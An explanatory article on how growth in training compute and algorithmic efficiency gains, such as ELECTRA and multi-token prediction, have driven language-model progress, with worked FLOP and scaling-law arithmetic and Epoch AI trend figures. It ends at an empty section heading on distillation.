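# Compute growth and efficiency gains in language models, and what they imply for forecasts

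## What do "tick" and "tock" mean for language models?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and it can produce answers, translations or computer code by picking one piece after another. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have improved as developers have trained them with more and more computing power ("compute") and researchers have found ways to get the same ability from less of it.

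"Tick" and "tock" are short names for these two lines, borrowed from the chipmaker Intel. For about a decade from the mid-2000s, Intel alternated between "ticks", which moved an existing processor design to a finer manufacturing process to pack in more transistors, and "tocks", which introduced a new design on the same process to make better use of those transistors.

For language models, a tick is progress from using more compute to train or run a model, and a tock is progress from needing less compute for the same ability. The analogy is loose because Intel's steps alternated on a schedule, whereas language models get both kinds of progress all the time, often in the same model.

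*RoBERTa* (2019) is an example of the mixture. It took BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before, and trained it for longer, in bigger batches and on more data. That is a tick, and it brought the model to 88.5 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, level with the 88.4 of a rival called XLNet. But *RoBERTa* also dropped one of BERT's training tasks and changed how the training procedure hid words from the model. With the training data held equal, the new procedure still beat BERT's published results. Using equal data doesn't guarantee equal compute, though, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain was a tock.

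A cleaner tock followed in March 2020, when Google's *More Efficient NLP Model Pre-training with ELECTRA* (Clark and Luong, 2020) presented a model that matched RoBERTa and XLNet on GLUE with less than a quarter of their compute.

Ticks also give researchers targets for tocks. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. Within months, researchers in Munich reached 74.0 with a model of 223 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of the size. In *Import AI 215* (2020), Jack Clark described this as a typical effect of large training runs. Once a big, simple model has shown that something can be done, other researchers have a reason to look for a way to do it with less compute. He added that the small system could do a much narrower range of things than GPT-3. This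 caveat applies to most claims about tocks, because "the same ability" nearly always means the same score on some test, and a model that uses less compute can match a larger one on that test while doing much worse on other tasks.

The tocks themselves are a mixed bag. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) sorts innovations into six groups:

- changes to the model's architecture
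- better processing or selection of data
- changes to the training process, such as a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters)
- techniques that make each training step cheaper, such as lower-precision arithmetic
- experiments on how to divide compute between a bigger model and more data
- methods for spreading training over many machines

The last group takes engineering ingenuity, but it fits the label awkwardly because its main use is to make larger training runs, or ticks, possible. Lower-precision arithmetic is also hard to classify. It saves time and money but leaves the number of arithmetic steps about the same, so whether it counts as a tock depends on which of these one measures.

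Some tocks mainly cut the cost of running a model. *ML and NLP Research Highlights of 2020*, in a section called "Scaling up—and down", covers both the growth of models such as GPT-3 and several ways to shrink them. These include pruning, which removes parts of a trained model; quantization, which stores its parameters with fewer digits; and distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one.

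### How a model learns, and how to score it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, the model works through an enormous body of text. At each position it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training algorithm then nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next would have got a higher probability. (BERT and its relatives learned by filling in hidden words instead, but the principle is the same.)

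Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Around 2020 this usually meant training for one narrow task, such as answering questions or judging whether a review was favourable. Developers now follow pretraining with a much larger programme of training, called post-training. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm reinforces whatever earned a good score. Inference means running the finished model to produce output.

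The standard score for pretraining is the loss, which is averaged over a large body of unseen text. Each token contributes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a probability of 50% contributes 0.69 and a probability of 5% contributes about 3.0. Lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same information as *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3.0 is a perplexity of about 20, which means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A loss of 2.0 is a perplexity of about seven.

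### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a computer adding or multiplying two numbers. A simple rule gives the total for a training run. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, or 4N. The sum is 6N per token, so over the whole run:

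training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so training took about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Clark put the speed of a top supercomputer costing $1 billion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second in 2020. Such a machine would have needed about nine days at full speed, which real training runs never reach.

The rule is approximate because it leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which is minor for short passages and grows with their length. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For those models, N should include only the parameters in use.

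Inference has no backward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token. For GPT-3 that is 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about a billionth of the compute used in training. But popular models produce many answers. Because training takes 6ND FLOP, total inference compute equals training compute once a model of any size has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, which for GPT-3 is 900 billion. Developers can also increase inference compute by having a model work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and this counts as a tick too.

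### What more compute buys

As late as April 2020, *The Cost of Training NLP Models* could offer no formula for how many FLOP a given level of performance requires. A footnote pointed to a recent analysis of how model size and compute affect perplexity as a possible source of hints. Work of that kind grew into what researchers call scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. A common form is:

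L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, which shrinks as N grows, and B/D^b is the loss added by the limited amount of training text, which shrinks as D grows. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from data, and the values depend on the architecture and the text.

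Compute has to multiply because the exponents are small. Suppose a and b are both 0.3, a round number near published estimates. Halving the size penalty then takes about ten times as many parameters, since 10^0.3 is about 2, and halving the data penalty takes about ten times as many tokens. Doing both takes about a hundred times the compute. The table shows a developer who starts with a loss 1.0 above the floor, grows the model and the data in balance, and wants to lower the loss in equal steps of 0.2.

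| Loss above the floor | Compute multiplier for this step | Total compute (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | – | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 450 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 46,000 |

Each equal reduction in loss requires multiplying compute, and the multiplier rises as loss approaches its minimum. Ticks can still be worthwhile because loss is a poor guide to usefulness. A small drop in loss can separate a model that often fails at a task from one that does it reliably.

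The same arithmetic makes small tocks valuable. If a better method cuts both A and B by 10%, the compute needed to reach any given loss falls by half. If a method changes the exponents instead, the saving depends on the size of the training run, so it is much harder to sum up in one number.

Forecasters often combine the two lines in a quantity called effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. For example, a run of 10^24 FLOP with methods twice as efficient as a chosen baseline has an effective compute of 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

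### Three meanings of "offset"

Do tocks offset ticks? People who ask this can have quite different things in mind, and the answers need not agree.

One meaning is that the compute needed for a fixed ability falls. ELECTRA offset RoBERTa in this sense. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found the same kind of offset across the field, with the compute needed for a set level of performance halving roughly every eight months over about a decade. This is a claim about methods and leaves open how people use the savings.

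A second meaning is that total compute use falls. Total use depends on budgets and demand as well as on methods, so it can rise even when the compute needed for a given result falls. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP in year one to train a model that passes a certain exam. By year two, better methods can produce a model that passes the same exam with 10^23 FLOP, but the developer uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a more capable one. The compute needed to pass the exam has fallen by 90%, while the developer's use of compute has tripled. Total inference compute can also rise as methods improve. If each answer takes a tenth of the compute and customers ask for twenty times as many answers, the total doubles.

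Developers have had a clear motive to behave this way. Clark (2021), in *Import AI 236*, relayed a prediction by Bryan Catanzaro of the chipmaker NVIDIA that within five years a company might spend a billion dollars on compute to train a single language model. Catanzaro reasoned that capabilities had tracked scale so closely that one model might be worth several billion dollars. A developer who believes this has reason to use a more efficient method to train a better model, on the same budget or a larger one.

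The third meaning is about whether efficiency gains alone could sustain progress if compute stopped growing. In the toy example, the developer's effective compute rises thirtyfold in a year, threefold from a larger budget and tenfold from better methods. If the budget had stayed at 10^24 FLOP, effective compute would still have risen tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, which the scaling law suggests using, that is about two thirds of the progress. So efficiency gains could sustain much of the progress, provided the developer would have found the same tenfold gain without the larger budget.

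That proviso is the weak point, because finding a better method can take a lot of compute. Clark described how Google used an AI system to search through a large space of possible designs for image-recognition models. The search used a great deal of energy and produced a family of models about twice as fast as their predecessors. As Clark put it, "you've gotta spend compute to make more efficient use of compute". Google could expect to recover the cost by running the faster models at scale, but it needed the compute for the search first.

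Other advances have needed very little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examines one innovation whose inventors trained all their models on a single machine with eight graphics chips. That figure covers only the published work, not any compute that other groups used on ideas that failed. If most gains need this little compute, tocks would continue after compute levelled off. But if most need as much as Google's search did, a halt to ticks would slow the tocks as well.

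## How fast has the computing power used to train language models grown?

Since 2020, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year. It grew much faster just before that. GPT-3 came ten months after RoBERTa and took more than 70 times as much compute.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | not published | about 10^20 per pass through its data |
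| RoBERTa (large) | July 2019 | 355 million | 2 trillion | 4.3 × 10^21 |
| T5 (largest version) | October 2019 | 11 billion | 1 trillion | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, gives the compute figures for RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-3. They follow the 6ND rule, except that the calculation counts only half of T5's parameters, because each token passes through either the half of the model that reads the input or the half that writes the output. GPT-2's total is a guess, because OpenAI didn't publish the number of training tokens. Its dataset held 40 gigabytes of text, which is about 10 billion tokens at four bytes each. Ten passes through the dataset would take about 10^21 FLOP.

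### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

The GPT-2 results were evidence for training bigger models. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained four models, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They tested the models on tasks without any fine-tuning. One test, LAMBADA, involves predicting the last word of a passage when the word makes sense only with long context. The smallest model had a perplexity of 35 (lower is better) and the largest 8.6, compared with a previous best of 99.8. Even the largest model could have learned more from its data, since its loss was still falling when training stopped.

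For RoBERTa, researchers at Facebook instead kept the architecture of BERT's large version and trained it on more text and for longer. BERT scored 81.8 on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions. The new training procedure raised the score to 87.3 on BERT's original text, using ten times as much text then raised it to 87.7, and training for five times as many steps raised it to 89.4. Part of the first and largest gain came from extra compute, because that run processed about three times as many sequences as BERT had. *RoBERTa* described BERT as "significantly undertrained", and even the longest run showed no sign of overfitting (learning the training text too closely to do well on new text).

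*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), by Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues at Google, examines whether developers should use extra compute for a larger model or for longer training when both help. The team turned every task into text in and text out, so that one model and one training procedure could handle translation, summaries and questions. This let them compare architectures, training objectives and datasets on equal terms. They then considered how best to use four times the compute, starting from a model with 220 million parameters.

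| Use of the extra compute | Score on SuperGLUE |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 71.4 |
| Same model, four times as many steps | 74.7 |
| Model twice as large, twice as many steps | 77.2 |
| Model four times as large, same number of steps | 78.0 |
| Four separate models, with their outputs averaged | 71.7 |

On this benchmark, enlarging the model was the best use of extra compute. Doubling both model size and training steps did slightly better on several other tests, and averaging the outputs of four models did best on some translation and summarisation tasks. Raffel and colleagues then scaled up their chosen method to 11 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The resulting model, T5, scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, just short of the human score of 89.8, while a version with 220 million parameters trained on the same number of tokens scored 76.2. The larger model set records on 18 of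 24 tasks, but none in translation, where the best systems used specialised ways of generating extra training data.

OpenAI based GPT-3 on the GPT-2 design, but changed how some layers compare tokens and used more than a hundred times as many parameters. GPT-3 did much better than GPT-2 on tasks for which neither model had been fine-tuned. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-2 answered 4% of the questions correctly, while GPT-3 answered about 30% after seeing some worked examples in its prompt. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and found that performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size.

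### The trend in 2018 and the trend now

Two years before GPT-3, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs across AI as a whole had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. This was a more than 300,000-fold increase. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period.

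The main chart in OpenAI's analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from an image-recognition network of 2012 to a Go-playing system of 2017. Better chips explained part of the rise in computing power, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop.

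Growth in training compute slowed soon after AlphaGo Zero. AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, and AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much, or around 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3 came two and a half years later and took only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Growth of ten times a year would have meant a 300-fold increase over that period.

Part of the explanation is that AlphaGo Zero was unusual, because it used most of its compute to play simulated games that generated its training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, left out AlphaGo Zero and a sister system in its 2024 analysis and still found that growth slowed, to about 4.2 times a year after 2018 for the ten largest models of any kind. It was unsure why. One plausible explanation is that early experiments used so little of the available hardware that researchers could scale up fast, until they needed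 large dedicated clusters to go further.

The computing power used to train language models grew very fast in 2019 and 2020 because they were catching up with the largest systems in other parts of AI. Epoch AI estimates that after they caught up, around the time of GPT-3, it grew by a factor of about 5.0 a year up to May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.1 to 7.3. As a check, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3 to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Growth of four times a year gives 10^25 FLOP for the largest model at that date, and five times a year gives 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25.

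The rate has held since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, gives 5 times a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. It also gives two figures that help to explain the growth. The cost of training rises 3.5 times a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance as it did a year earlier. Multiplying them gives the growth in compute that a developer can pay for:

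3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

This is close to the measured 5. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and better chips for the rest. The close match is partly luck, because the chip figure covers only the years since 2023 and the improvement came in bursts. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

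Cheaper chips reduce the cost of ticks. Like tocks, they let a developer do more with the same budget, but they aren't tocks because they don't change the number of FLOP needed for a given ability.

### Estimating compute that developers keep secret

OpenAI published GPT-3's size and token count, but leading developers have since become much more secretive. Many recent points on the trend are therefore estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, describes three methods for making them.

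When a model's architecture and the amount of training data are public, Epoch AI counts operations, as the 6ND rule does. If it knows the hardware instead, it multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and a utilisation rate. That rate is usually 30–50%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

RoBERTa's published details are enough to estimate the compute for its first 100,000 training steps both ways. The run took 1,024 NVIDIA V100 chips about a day. Assuming 30% utilisation and a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, that comes to 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Counting operations gives 9 × 10^20, just over a quarter as much, which implies that the chips ran at only about 8% of their peak. Epoch AI prefers counting operations because actual utilisation can differ this much from the assumed figure.

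The third method is for models whose developers disclose very little. Epoch AI fits curves that relate compute to benchmark scores for models with known compute, then uses those curves to estimate the undisclosed compute of other models from their scores. To find candidates for *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, Epoch AI also searched for models that scored at least as well as the lowest-scoring models known to have passed that threshold.

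Estimating compute from benchmark scores can make a tock look like a tick. If a developer finds a more efficient method, its model scores higher, and the curve converts the higher score into a higher compute estimate. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency, and it warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores.

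Epoch AI's confidence labels indicate how far off its estimates could be. An estimate marked "Confident" should be within a factor of 3 of the truth nine times out of ten, one marked "Likely" within a factor of 10, and one marked "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The GPT-4 estimate is marked "Speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports of the model's hardware and training time. GPT-4 could therefore have taken anywhere from 2 to 2,000 times as much compute as GPT-3.

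The growth rate is more certain than that, because errors in different models partly cancel out and because the total increase is so large. If the estimates for all of the newest models were ten times too high, compute would have grown 1,000-fold since 2020 rather than 10,000-fold, or about 3.3-fold a year. If they were all ten times too low, it would have grown about 7.3-fold a year. Either error would matter a lot to a forecaster, but compute would still have grown very fast.

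### Why parameter counts stopped tracking compute

People often used to describe a model's scale by its number of parameters. This was always a rough guide, since training compute depends on parameters multiplied by tokens. RoBERTa took about as much compute to train as the version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters, which was more than seven times its size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP each for two DeepMind models, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion. Chinchilla performed better despite being smaller.

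The largest models kept getting larger until GPT-4, after which the trend reversed. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, while two of the best models of late 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had about 200 billion and 400 billion respectively.

Neither company had published these numbers, so Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, inferred them from speed and price. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so a smaller model is usually faster and cheaper to run. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o produced 100–150 tokens per second, roughly twice the speed of GPT-4 Turbo, which was released between the two. Erdil compared these figures with a theoretical model of what GPT-4 would cost to run on recent chips,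 and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4.

That estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, as Erdil said, and it depends on how much profit OpenAI was making. Models with public parameter counts provide firmer evidence. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, both beat the original GPT-4 on an index of many benchmarks.

Erdil's main explanation is demand. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, developers had far more users to serve than they had planned for, and serving each token takes about 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters. Raffel and colleagues had pointed out in 2019 that a larger model takes more compute to use, while the compute spent training a small one for longer is spread over all its later uses.

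For example, suppose that a model half the size of GPT-3 could match it after training on three times as many tokens. GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and serving 3 trillion tokens with it would take another 1.05 × 10^24. The smaller model would take 50% more compute to train but half as much to serve, reducing the total by 27%.

Other changes pushed the same way:

- The Chinchilla result persuaded developers that they had been making models too large for the amount of text they used.
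- Developers used distillation. Erdil thought it likely that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came about this way.
- Models that reason at length before answering generate many more tokens, so the compute needed for each token matters more.
- Developers began to spend compute on generating training data, which adds to the compute behind a model without adding to its size.

Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking, because the Chinchilla correction could happen only once and very small models probably have limits that good data can't overcome. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

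At least one model, GPT-4.5, fits the reversal Erdil forecast. OpenAI introduced it in February 2025 as its largest model yet. But the forecast was about most models of that generation, and there aren't enough published parameter counts to score it. Erdil's forecast for the following three years runs into 2028.

OpenAI's next flagship also makes a simple return to growth look doubtful. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5 broke the pattern in which each flagship took more compute than the last. OpenAI was getting good results from post-training, and it probably felt that competition left it too little time to use more compute. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5. The GPT-6 models of 2026 are far more capable, but that can't confirm the forecast, since better methods also raise scores. Training compute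 is a poor guide to parameter count, for the reasons above.

The training compute figures in this section cover the final training run and exclude the experiments that lead up to it. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had probably used more compute in total, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

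### Money, power and chips

In 2018 OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware costing a few million dollars. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extends current trends to the end of the decade. By then the largest models would take 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion each, close to 1% of a year's US economic output. Epoch AI considers this feasible if AI companies' revenue keeps tripling every year, as it had recently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in the second *International AI Safety Report*. They note that developers have announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but that shortages of energy or data could plausibly slow progress before 2030.

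The largest known AI data centre in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that its capacity equals that of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips, each of which can do about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the site could in principle train GPT-3 in about nine minutes. In 100 days it could do 5 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 16,000 times the total used to train GPT-3. Meta plans to have Hyperion, a site more than twice as large, by January 2028.

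Sites like these need about a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, and take about two years to build. Compute growing fivefold a year increases nearly thirtyfold in that time. To stay on the trend, a developer has to commit to a site when its largest training run is about a thirtieth of the size the site will have to handle.

Chip supply may be the tightest limit. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, down from about 6 times in 2023. Training runs can grow faster than the supply for a while because each one uses only a small share of it. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated this share at about 2.5% of installed capacity, and expected capacity to grow 2.3 times a year. If the largest run keeps growing four to five times a year, it will need every AI chip in the world between 2030 and 2032.

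## How do new training objectives and distillation save computing power?

If the largest training runs eventually need every AI chip in the world, developers will have to get more out of each FLOP. One way is to change the training objective, the task a model practises during pretraining, so that it learns more from the same text and compute. Another is distillation, where a small "student" model learns from a trained "teacher" model. Both can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a given model, but distillation requires a teacher, which also takes compute to train.

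### Learning from hidden words

GPT models predict each token from the ones before it. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google (2018) built a model that uses the words on both sides. Such a model can't train by predicting every word in a passage, because its input would already contain the answers. The researchers therefore hid some of the tokens and trained the model to restore them, which is called masked language modelling.

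BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of those with a special mask marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. It uses this mixture because the mask marker never appears after training, so a model trained only on passages full of markers would be slightly less suited to ordinary text.

The loss covers only the chosen tokens. In a 512-token passage, the computer processes all 512 tokens, but the model can learn from its errors on only about 77.

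### ELECTRA

ELECTRA gets a training signal from every token by training two networks together, a small generator and a larger discriminator. Suppose the procedure hides "wrote" and "patient" in the sentence "The doctor wrote a prescription for the patient".

1. The generator, a small masked language model, fills the blanks by sampling from its own predictions. Say it produces "signed" and "patient".
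2. The discriminator receives the complete sentence "The doctor signed a prescription for the patient". For each of the eight tokens, it estimates the probability that the token is original.
3. The right answer is "replaced" for "signed" and "original" for the other seven. "Patient" counts as original because the generator happened to guess correctly.
4. After pretraining, developers throw the generator away and fine-tune the discriminator.

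The training algorithm minimises a combined loss:

L = L_generator + 50 × L_discriminator

L_generator is the usual masked-language-modelling loss, summed over the hidden tokens. L_discriminator is summed over all tokens. Each token contributes −ln D if it is original and −ln(1 − D) if it isn't, where D is the estimated probability that the token is original.

Suppose the generator gave "wrote" a probability of 20% and "patient" 50%. Its loss is 1.61 + 0.69 = 2.30. If the discriminator gives each of the seven original tokens a D of 0.9 and "signed" a D of 0.6, its loss is 7 × 0.105 + 0.92 = 1.65. The combined loss is 2.30 + 50 × 1.65, or about 85. The discriminator's loss is multiplied by 50 because choosing between two answers usually produces a much smaller loss than choosing among a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

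ELECTRA's generator trains only to fill in the blanks correctly, whereas the generator in a generative adversarial network, a similar setup, trains to fool the discriminator. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) also tested an adversarial version and found it worse. The adversarial generator restored 58% of hidden tokens correctly, compared with 65% for the ordinary one, and its guesses had little variety.

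The generator also has to be small. Using one as large as the discriminator would roughly double the compute per step, and it gave worse results even over the same number of steps. Generators a quarter to half the discriminator's size worked best, possibly because stronger ones made the discriminator's task too hard.

To find out where the gain came from, Clark and colleagues trained several models that lie between BERT and ELECTRA.

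| Training task | Score on GLUE |
|---|---|
| BERT | 82.2 |
| BERT, with the generator's guesses instead of mask markers | 82.4 |
| ELECTRA, with a loss on only the 15% of tokens chosen for hiding | 82.4 |
| Restoring every token, with the generator's guesses in the input | 84.3 |
| ELECTRA | 85.0 |

Most of the gain came from learning from all the tokens. Removing the mask marker added only 0.2 points. The last 0.7 points are harder to explain, but Clark and colleagues speculated that a discriminator uses its parameters better because it doesn't have to model every word that could fill a position.

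The savings were large, as this selection of their results shows.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 117 million | 4.0 × 10^19 | 78.8 |
| BERT-Small | 14 million | 1.4 × 10^18 | 75.1 |
| ELECTRA-Small | 14 million | 1.4 × 10^18 | 79.9 |
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 6.4 × 10^19 | 82.2 |
| ELECTRA-Base | 110 million | 6.4 × 10^19 | 85.1 |
| BERT-Large, retrained for longer | 335 million | 7.1 × 10^20 | 87.2 |
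| ELECTRA-Large, 400,000 steps | 335 million | 7.1 × 10^20 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa | 356 million | 3.2 × 10^21 | 88.9 |
| ELECTRA-Large, 1.75 million steps | 335 million | 3.1 × 10^21 | 89.5 |

(RoBERTa's figure is lower than the 4.3 × 10^21 given earlier mainly because Clark and colleagues counted the backward pass as equal to the forward pass, not twice as large.)

ELECTRA-Small trained in four days on one V100 chip and beat GPT, the 2018 predecessor of GPT-2, on the GLUE benchmark, although GPT had used about 29 times as much compute. That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the new objective. GPT processes text only from left to right, which is a handicap on GLUE, and BERT had already shown the benefit of using both directions. Comparing ELECTRA-Small with BERT-Small isolates the effect of the objective better. After 12 hours, an eighth of its full training, ELECTRA-Small scored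 76.0, already above BERT-Small's final score.

The shorter training run of ELECTRA-Large matched RoBERTa, though the two models used different training data. Google then trained ELECTRA-Large with 4.4 times as much compute, about the same amount as RoBERTa, and the score rose by half a point. So even here, the developer used the saving to get a better model.

The advantage over BERT at equal compute was 4.8 points for the small models, 2.9 for the base models and 1.8 for the large ones. It's hard to say how far the compute saving shrank, because each extra point is harder to get near the top of a test. But the savings, at least eightfold for the small model and 4.5-fold against RoBERTa, also hint that the gain is scale-dependent, meaning its size changes with the amount of training compute.

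### Why ELECTRA didn't carry over to chatbots

Researchers continued to develop ELECTRA's method for models that classify text. In *Fast-Electra For Efficient Pre-Training*, Dong, Liu and colleagues trained the generator separately from the main model so that ELECTRA-style pretraining could work at larger scale. The models behind chatbots did not adopt ELECTRA's objective, for good reasons.

ELECTRA's discriminator can't write text the way a chatbot does, because a chatbot needs a probability for every possible next token. The discriminator gives one number for a token that is already in place, and it gets that number from the words on both sides, including later words that don't exist yet when a model is writing.

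It is possible to turn the discriminator into a predictor, at least for filling blanks. Clark and colleagues derived a formula for this:

p(x) = D(x) × g(x) / [a × (1 − D(x)) + g(x)]

Here g(x) is the generator's probability for the word x, D(x) is the discriminator's estimate when x fills the blank, and a is the number of unmasked tokens for each masked one, about 5.7. The discriminator has to assess each candidate in the blank, so the researchers tried only the generator's 100 most likely words. ELECTRA-Base filled 75.5% of the blanks correctly, slightly fewer than BERT-Base's 77.9%, despite using much more computation to fill them.

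Left-to-right models like GPT also had much less to gain from ELECTRA's objective. The largest part of ELECTRA's saving over BERT came from computing a prediction error on every token instead of a small fraction of them, and GPT already does that.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Developers of models that generate text have instead tried to make the model learn more from each position. In multi-token prediction, the model predicts the next token and also uses extra output modules, called heads, to predict several tokens after it. This is meant to push the model to plan beyond the next word.

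*Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi et al., 2024) reported that training models to predict several tokens at once did not increase training time. Its model with 13 billion parameters solved 12% more problems than a comparable next-token model on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and 17% more on MBPP, a similar test. The benefit grew with model size. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 brought the method to frontier-scale pretraining and that DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 now use it too.

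Teoh's own measurements are less flattering to the standard method. He trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters on the same 31.5 billion tokens, with three extra heads where he used multi-token prediction. He also tested a variant, Soft-MTP. These are the results for the largest size:

| | Next token only | Standard multi-token | Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute per token (billion FLOP) | 8.2 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
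| Perplexity (lower is better) | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
| Average accuracy on eight tests | 56.8% | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K), after fine-tuning | 47.7% | 48.6% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval, at least one success in 64 tries, after fine-tuning | 39.0% | 40.9% | 43.9% |
| Speed of generating text | 1 | 1.74 | 1.76 |

The extra heads raised training compute by 26% per token. Perplexity got slightly worse, average accuracy hardly changed, and the gains in maths and programming were modest. The plain model would probably also have improved with 26% more training, so multi-token prediction doesn't clearly save training compute at this size. Larger models may benefit more, as Gloeckle and colleagues found, and their overhead should be smaller because the final step, scoring the whole vocabulary, is a smaller share of their computation.

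The gain in speed is much clearer, and it comes from speculative decoding. The extra heads draft the next few tokens with little computation, then the full model checks the draft in one pass and keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects. Teoh's largest standard model accepted an average of 1.67 of the three drafted tokens, and each check yields one more token from the model itself. A pass over four positions therefore produces 2.67 tokens on average, which takes about 1.5 times as many FLOP per token as ordinary generation. It still takes less chip time because the chip reads the parameters from memory once per pass, not once per token.

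Soft-MTP changes what the extra heads learn from. Teoh split the standard training signal into two parts. The first pulls each extra head towards the probabilities that the model gives once it has read the intervening words. The second comes from the difference between those probabilities and the single word that appeared in the text. This second part made up about 80% of the signal from the extra heads to the body of the model, but its signal-to-noise ratio was about a quarter of the first part's. Soft-MTP removes the second part from everything except the shared output layer, with one changed line of code and no extra compute. Most of the model then learns from a full set of probabilities instead of a single right answer, which is the central idea of distillation.

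### How distillation works

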